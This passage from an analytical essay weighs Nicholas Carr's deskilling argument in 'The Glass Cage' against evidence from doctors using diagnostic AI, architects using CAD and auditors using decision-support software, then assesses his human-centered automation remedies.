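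The clearest randomised evidence on learners comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. A quiz taken right after one task is weak evidence about years of medical training, but a hospital could run the same kind of trial with residents reading X-rays.

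Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the AI to trainees and early-career endoscopists first, because it helped only the less experienced doctors. This is sensible advice for the patients those doctors see this year. Carr would probably resist it, though, because it gives the tool to the people with the most still to learn. The recommendation is also based on a trial that included no beginners.

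### If the machine is the better diagnostician

All this matters less if the tool is better than the doctor and always available. Carr wrote in 2015 that computers could supply useful information but could not match an experienced doctor's ability to "grasp the intricacies of a patient's condition" or to guide the patient back to health. He did not expect faster processors to change this, because he thought computers were limited by not being alive.

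That forecast has not held up for diagnosis. Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026) reports on a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage scenarios, recommending tests and managing cases. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, and much stronger models have followed. The physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly equals or beats doctors at diagnosis, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they argue that doctors must remain accountable for treatment, which involves weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome. Their argument supports part of Carr's claim about guiding patients, but he based that claim on computers being unable to do the work, while they say a person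 has to be responsible for it however accurate the computer becomes.

If the machine diagnoses better, some loss of human skill may be acceptable. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System, offered a precedent at a Newsweek conference that Tanner covered. He used to worry that young surgeons who learned to operate through small incisions or with robots would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they don't need to know how, because the technology can now deal with many of the complications that once required open surgery.

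Chehade's example only partly answers Carr's objection that every system eventually fails. Chehade said that "many" complications no longer require open surgery, which implies that some still do, and he gave no figures on how those patients fare. Still, his example shows that doctors don't all need to keep up an old skill in case the tool that replaced it fails. The backup can be a better tool or a few specialists who keep the skill up.

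Unlike a surgeon, who usually knows when an operation is going wrong, a radiologist looking at an unmarked mammogram cannot tell whether the AI has missed something. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial accompanied Taib's study, warned that an update to the AI or the mammography machine could change the AI's accuracy without even experienced radiologists noticing. Radiologists therefore need their skills every day to check for such errors, not just when the system goes down.

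When Taib's radiologists worked alone, they could find most of the cancers that the AI had missed, but they could not when they worked with it. These results suggest that even skilled readers are a poor safeguard against the AI's mistakes once they have seen its output, whereas Carr tends to assume that a well-practised expert will be a good one.

### What hospitals and medical schools are trying

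Lenharo cites a 2026 survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Diaz reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (2026) that hospitals have begun to respond with safeguards meant to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Dyrda reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (2026) that every AI tool at the hospital system Banner Health goes through a review before it reaches trainees. The system's president of academic delivery fears that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely.

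Other proposals aim to catch the AI's errors. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. This seems the most promising of the proposals for silent errors, because it does not depend on a busy radiologist staying suspicious. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises residents to write a line every time they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that after a year they have a record of where it fails in their own department. That could also preserve some of the practice that Carr values, but only if residents form an opinion before they see the AI's. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends education at every stage of a career and a way for doctors to report the AI's mistakes with little extra work.

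Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures preserves unaided skill. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Endoscopy units are well placed to look for one, since many already track how often each doctor finds a polyp or adenoma. If they switched the AI off for a random sample of procedures and tracked detection in those separately, they would notice a decline like the Polish one within months.

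## Architects, auditors and Carr's proposed remedies

Jacob (2017) recalls in *Architecture Enters the Age of Post-Digital Drawing* that computers began to replace drawing boards in earnest in the mid-1990s, and that drawing by hand came to seem out of date. Carr discusses this change in "World and Screen", the sixth chapter of *The Glass Cage*. He agrees that computer-aided design (CAD) has made room for experiment and doesn't ask architects to give it up, but he worries about the first stage of a project, when the architect is still working out what the building should be.

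### Designing a roof by hand and in a model

Carr bases his account of sketching on the work of Nigel Cross, a British design scholar. Michael Kilkelly, who writes about software for architects, quotes the key passage in his essay on the book, which describes sketching as a way for designers to explore the problem and the solution together. A client's brief leaves much of the problem unstated, and the architect discovers the rest by trying out answers. A rough sketch helps because it is vague. Cross, quoted by Heylighen and Nijs, thinks sketching suits the "uncertain, ambiguous and exploratory" character of early design.

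Suppose an architect is designing the roof of a village school. The architect draws a few loose lines on tracing paper, and one runs past the wall. Looking again, the architect sees that the stray line could be a canopy where children wait when it rains. The brief didn't mention waiting children. In the next sketch, the architect deepens the canopy and moves the entrance beneath it, so within a few minutes both the problem and the solution have changed.

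In a parametric model, the architect first describes the roof as a set of numbers and the rules that connect them. Changing the slope from 15 to 25 degrees, for example, can raise a central ridge from 1.6 to 2.8 metres above the walls. The software instantly redraws the gables, rafters and other parts that depend on the slope. The architect can look at fifty roofs in an afternoon, but all fifty are the same kind of roof, because none of the numbers stands for a canopy. To add one, the architect has to rebuild part of the model, which Kilkelly says takes time, so it is easier to keep adjusting the slope. Carr fears that the machine's speed and exactness "may cut short the messy and painstaking process of exploration" behind the best designs.

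An architect can still sketch first and model afterwards. Carr's claim is about what architects tend to do once they have modelling software, so it needs evidence about their behaviour.

### What architects say about CAD

Much of the evidence is testimony. Carr quotes the Italian architect Renzo Piano's complaint that computers "make everything very fast", according to *6b. Fast is bad?* (2016), a class blog about the book. In another interview, quoted by Witold Rybczynski in Slate, Piano said computers were so fast that you could have a baby in nine weeks, but that a baby still needs nine months. Rybczynski, who trained as an architect in the 1960s, thought that computers made architects more productive but left them with "more time at the keyboard, less time thinking". An architect he interviewed about a building of the mid-1970s recalled that drawings then took so long to produce that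 the work demanded very rigorous thought.

The American architect Michael Graves accepted computers for presenting a finished design but thought sketching was vital to reaching one, according to ArchDaily's *Michael Graves in Defense of Drawing*. Yet in *The Lost Art of Drawing*, Graves (2012) allowed that a handmade drawing could be on paper or an electronic tablet. If he is right, the tool can be digital as long as it lets the architect be vague, and software could be designed to do that.

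CAD's defenders can point to buildings such as the Phaeno Science Center in Wolfsburg, which Zaha Hadid's firm completed in 2005. Gibson (2007) says in *The Building, Digitally Remastered* that it is one of several that would have been difficult or even impossible to engineer fifteen years earlier. The critic Paul Goldberger told Big Think that technology now lets architects build almost any shape they can imagine, but that the computer can't do the imagining. With this distinction, Carr could accept every gain in construction and still worry about how architects conceive buildings. But the two may not be so separate, since Stangl (2013) argues in *How digital tools shape the way architects think* that digital tools also extended the range of forms architects design with.

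Piano, Graves and Rybczynski all learned to draw before CAD arrived. They can describe what sketching does for them, but not how they would have designed if they had learned on a computer. They may also miss the methods of their youth.

### Experiments with blindfolded architects

If sketching is as important as Carr thinks, architects should design worse without it. Bilda and Gero (2006), in *Reasoning with Internal and External Representations*, tested this with six award-winning architects, each with more than 15 years of practice. Each architect designed two houses for the same site, at least a month apart. For one, they could sketch as usual. For the other, they memorised the brief, put on a blindfold and designed aloud for 45 minutes, then took it off and quickly drew what they had in mind.

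Three experienced architects marked the designs out of ten, without knowing that half came from blindfolded sessions. The blindfolded designs averaged 7.1 for meeting the brief, compared with 6.0 for the sketched ones, and 6.8 for practicality, compared with 5.6. Their innovation scores were almost the same, at 5.0 and 5.1. Bilda and Gero found no significant difference in overall quality. In a related paper, *To sketch or not to sketch?* (2006), Bilda, Gero and Purcell concluded that sketching is not essential for expert architects in the early phases of design.

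The blindfolded designs may have scored higher because of the brief. Every architect designed a house for two artists while blindfolded and a house for a couple with five children while sketching, and the family house may have been harder. With only six architects, the experiment could also have missed a benefit of sketching. The three who wore the blindfold first found it frustrating. They thought putting their ideas on paper would have shown them the problem quickly and changed the direction of their thinking, which is Cross's point. The other three, who already knew the site, were more satisfied.

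The architects also seem to have reached the limits of their working memory. In a later analysis, *The impact of working memory limitations on the design process during conceptualization* (2007), Bilda and Gero report that after about 20 minutes all six were less mentally active when blindfolded than when sketching. In the second half of the blindfolded sessions, the links between their ideas also reached less far. A real project lasts months, so an architect would need some kind of drawing long before the end.

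None of the architects used CAD in these sessions, so the experiment doesn't compare sketching with CAD. Bilda and Gero nevertheless question in *Do We Need CAD during Conceptual Design?* whether architects need it at that stage. The results are mixed for Carr's argument. They weaken the idea that an expert needs a pencil to think, and they suggest that a veteran could work out a design mentally before opening any software. But these architects had years of practice, and the experiment doesn't show whether someone who had never sketched could do the same. Students would then be most at risk, because they might never acquire the skill.

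### What students and their teachers report

Vivek Haldar, who looked for research on CAD after reading *The Glass Cage*, summarises a survey of architecture students. The students did not think CAD could make them lazy designers, and 77.8% agreed that it enhanced their creativity. They blamed their lack of enthusiasm on having to present hand-drafted designs, which they found burdensome and a waste of time.

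This is weak evidence against Carr, because students who have always used CAD have little to compare it with, and people who lack a skill have difficulty noticing that they lack it. But the same caution applies to testimony that supports Carr, including from the doctors who told Hoff they were losing clinical knowledge. The students' complaint about drafting is also compatible with Carr's argument, because drafting a finished plan by hand is slow copying, and he is defending sketching, which architects use to work out what to draw.

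Haldar also summarises an essay, *CAD and creativity: Does the computer really help?*, which argues that CAD helps students who have good ideas but draw badly, but also lets weak designers produce dazzling presentations of buildings that are "most certainly not good design". Before CAD, the essay argues, students seldom combined excellent presentation with poor design, probably because drawing and designing call on much the same visual sensitivity. Teachers could therefore learn something about a student's design ability from the quality of the drawing. CAD makes this harder, much as chatbots make it harder to judge a student from a paper. The essay adds that some curved shells are easy to generate in CAD but hard to draw by hand, which may lead students to mistake an unusual shape for a creative one.

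Software that generates images from a written request fits Carr's argument less neatly. It accepts a vague idea, so the architect doesn't have to settle dimensions early. But it returns a polished picture, which may discourage the second look that turned a stray line into a canopy. In 2026 Architizer, an architecture site, discussed a "frightening graphic" from the AI company Anthropic that purports to show which professions AI is most likely to automate. A chart of the tasks AI could take over can't show whether architects who use AI get worse at design.

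### Auditors and their software

Carr's best workplace evidence comes from accountants, because researchers tested them without their software. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, studied auditors at three major international firms. As Carr describes it, the software at two of the firms asked basic questions about a client and then recommended business risks to include in the audit file. At the third firm, auditors had to choose the relevant risks themselves from a list of possible ones.

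In the test, auditors had to work without their firm's software and list the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. Those who normally used the less helpful software listed more relevant risks, as Dowling and colleagues had predicted. Carr reports this as a "significantly stronger understanding" of risk, but the test measured how many risks people could name. The researchers called the study exploratory and its evidence preliminary.

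The study has an advantage over the river-crossing puzzle because its participants were working professionals who had used their systems for a long time. But they were not randomly assigned to firms, which may recruit different people, train them differently and serve different clients. Only one firm had the simpler software, so anything else unusual about that firm could explain the result.

The simpler software may also have prepared its users for the test. They regularly read a list of possible risks, and the test asked them to write such a list. They may have remembered more of the list without understanding any client's business better. Better recall would still count as learning and fit the generation effect, but it would be a narrower result than the loss of expertise Carr describes.

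The study tested declarative knowledge, which is knowledge that a person can state. An experienced auditor's sense that a manager's explanation is implausible is tacit, and it wouldn't appear on a list of risks. In the puzzle experiment, guidance weakened players' ability to state the rule but not their feel for the moves, so a difference in stated knowledge doesn't necessarily extend to judgement. The study also didn't measure how well auditors performed with the software's help. The firms with the more advanced software may have recorded more of the relevant risks in their actual audits, because the software supplied them.

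Carr says much less about law. In the Atlantic essay, he mentions that attorneys use computers in document discovery, the search through papers for evidence in a lawsuit, but he gives no indication that their skills have suffered. Haldar notes a parallel between CAD and the tools that help programmers write code. The trial of 52 software engineers, in which those with an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards, is better evidence than this parallel.

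### Software that keeps people working

Carr's general remedy is human-centered automation. Designers usually practise what he calls technology-centered automation, which gives the computer all the work it can do and leaves people the rest. He wants designers to start from users' strengths and limitations, then divide the work so that users stay "in the loop rather than out of it", as strategy+business' *Automation's Adverse Effects* quotes him.

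In the *Atlantic*, Carr suggests three measures. First, software can return control to the person at frequent but irregular intervals, so that a pilot, for example, stays alert and keeps practising. Second, designers can limit what they automate so that people still have challenging tasks. Carr told the interviewer Jenny Shank that, with diagnostic software, research suggests experienced professionals do better when they work through the problem before seeing the computer's suggestions. Third, software can build in practice by making users repeat difficult tasks. Mike Bulajewski, in *What Drives Automation?*, a review of the book, imagines a spell-checker that lets writers try to correct their own mistakes.

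These measures don't all suit every profession. An architect has no controls that a computer could suddenly return, so limiting automation makes more sense. Kilkelly would let software renumber the sheets in a set of drawings, since nobody learns anything from it, and leave the thinking to the architect. Some architecture schools also limit beginners' use of computers. Slate reported that the University of Miami introduced computers only in the second year, and that Yale required students on a summer programme in Rome to sketch by hand.

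There is some evidence that accounting software can teach its users. The conference paper *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* describes an experiment with two changes to such software. One arranged information on the screen the way experts organise it, and the other gave explanations automatically instead of only when users asked. The full version reports that novices worked through a series of reenacted client engagements over three days, and that both changes helped them organise their knowledge more as experts do. Because the experiment was short and involved novices, it doesn't show that such software would preserve a veteran's skill. But it does suggest that how much people learn from a tool depends partly on its design.

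Carr doubts that many companies would buy software like this. "Learning requires inefficiency," he writes, and businesses that want productivity and profit would rarely accept the lost speed. Individuals also tend to choose the program that makes their work easier. This admission undermines his remedy, because his case for building such tools doesn't give anyone a reason to choose them.

The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Glass Cage' asks* found Carr's argument weakest on remedies, because his solutions "pale in comparison" to the problems. Public Discourse said he offered only a few suggestions. Laracy, in *Automation versus Artistry*, thought Carr conceded too much, and would himself reject some forms of automation altogether. Carr writes approvingly that some early users of adaptive systems felt they were working with a colleague, but Laracy suspects that such software may be the most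 dangerous kind, because it could displace real colleagues.

### Whether designers' distrust is the cause

Bulajewski, who designs software interfaces, accepts much of Carr's complaint but thinks he has misidentified the cause. Carr blames a design philosophy that treats people as weak and unreliable. Yet designers who see themselves as champions of the user also remove effort wherever they can, to help people reach their goals quickly. When the design consultant Peter Merholz called for simple devices that take little skill to operate, Carr treated this as technology-centered thinking. Bulajewski answers that most designers mean the same thing by human-centered design. In *No Dream of the Gift of Idle Hours* (2015), a post on his own site, he writes that designers are at least as guilty as engineers, because they have succeeded at designing "under a flawed set of assumptions".

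Carr's favourite example of software that challenges its user is the video game Red Dead Redemption, in which he failed a mission repeatedly before succeeding. He wants other software to offer similar challenges. Bulajewski replies that designers would ruin the game if they treated finishing it as the player's goal and removed every obstacle to it. But somebody writing a report or driving to work has a goal beyond the activity, and will usually see an obstacle as a fault.

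Bulajewski seems to be right about this, and the puzzle experiment supports him. Many designers would grey out illegal moves to help the player, but players who had this feature learned less. If kindness can cause the problem as easily as distrust, asking designers to care more about people won't solve it. They would have to make software harder to use than people want, and defend that decision to customers.

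Regulation may be another reason that software leaves less to individual judgement. Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit process*, studied a system that one of the four largest accounting firms had built in response to stricter regulation. The system guides audit teams to follow the firm's methods and professional standards. A firm with that aim has a good reason to limit auditors' discretion, whatever its software designers think of people.

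### Who gets to choose the tool

Carr told Shank that he had talked to architects who were deliberately relying less on computers and going back to sketching and building models by hand. Jacob, too, saw a return to drawing, which he thought marked a generational change in architecture. Carr believes some professionals have more freedom than factory workers to decide how they use technology. But he sees many hospitals and businesses requiring highly automated software even when it dulls their employees' skills.

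The difference matters because whoever pays for slower work does not always benefit from it. An architect who runs a firm can spend an extra week sketching and keep whatever skill or better design results. An audit firm that slowed its staff down to help them learn would pay for the time, but the auditors could take the skill to another employer. A junior auditor who wanted to practice might have no way to turn off the recommendations.

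A regulator could help by asking every competitor to accept the same loss of speed. Carr reports that in January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly manually more often. But regulators can also push firms to rely more on software, as they did with the accounting firm that built its software to satisfy stricter rules. For Carr's remedy to work in auditing, regulators would have to check what auditors can do without the software as well as whether each file complies.
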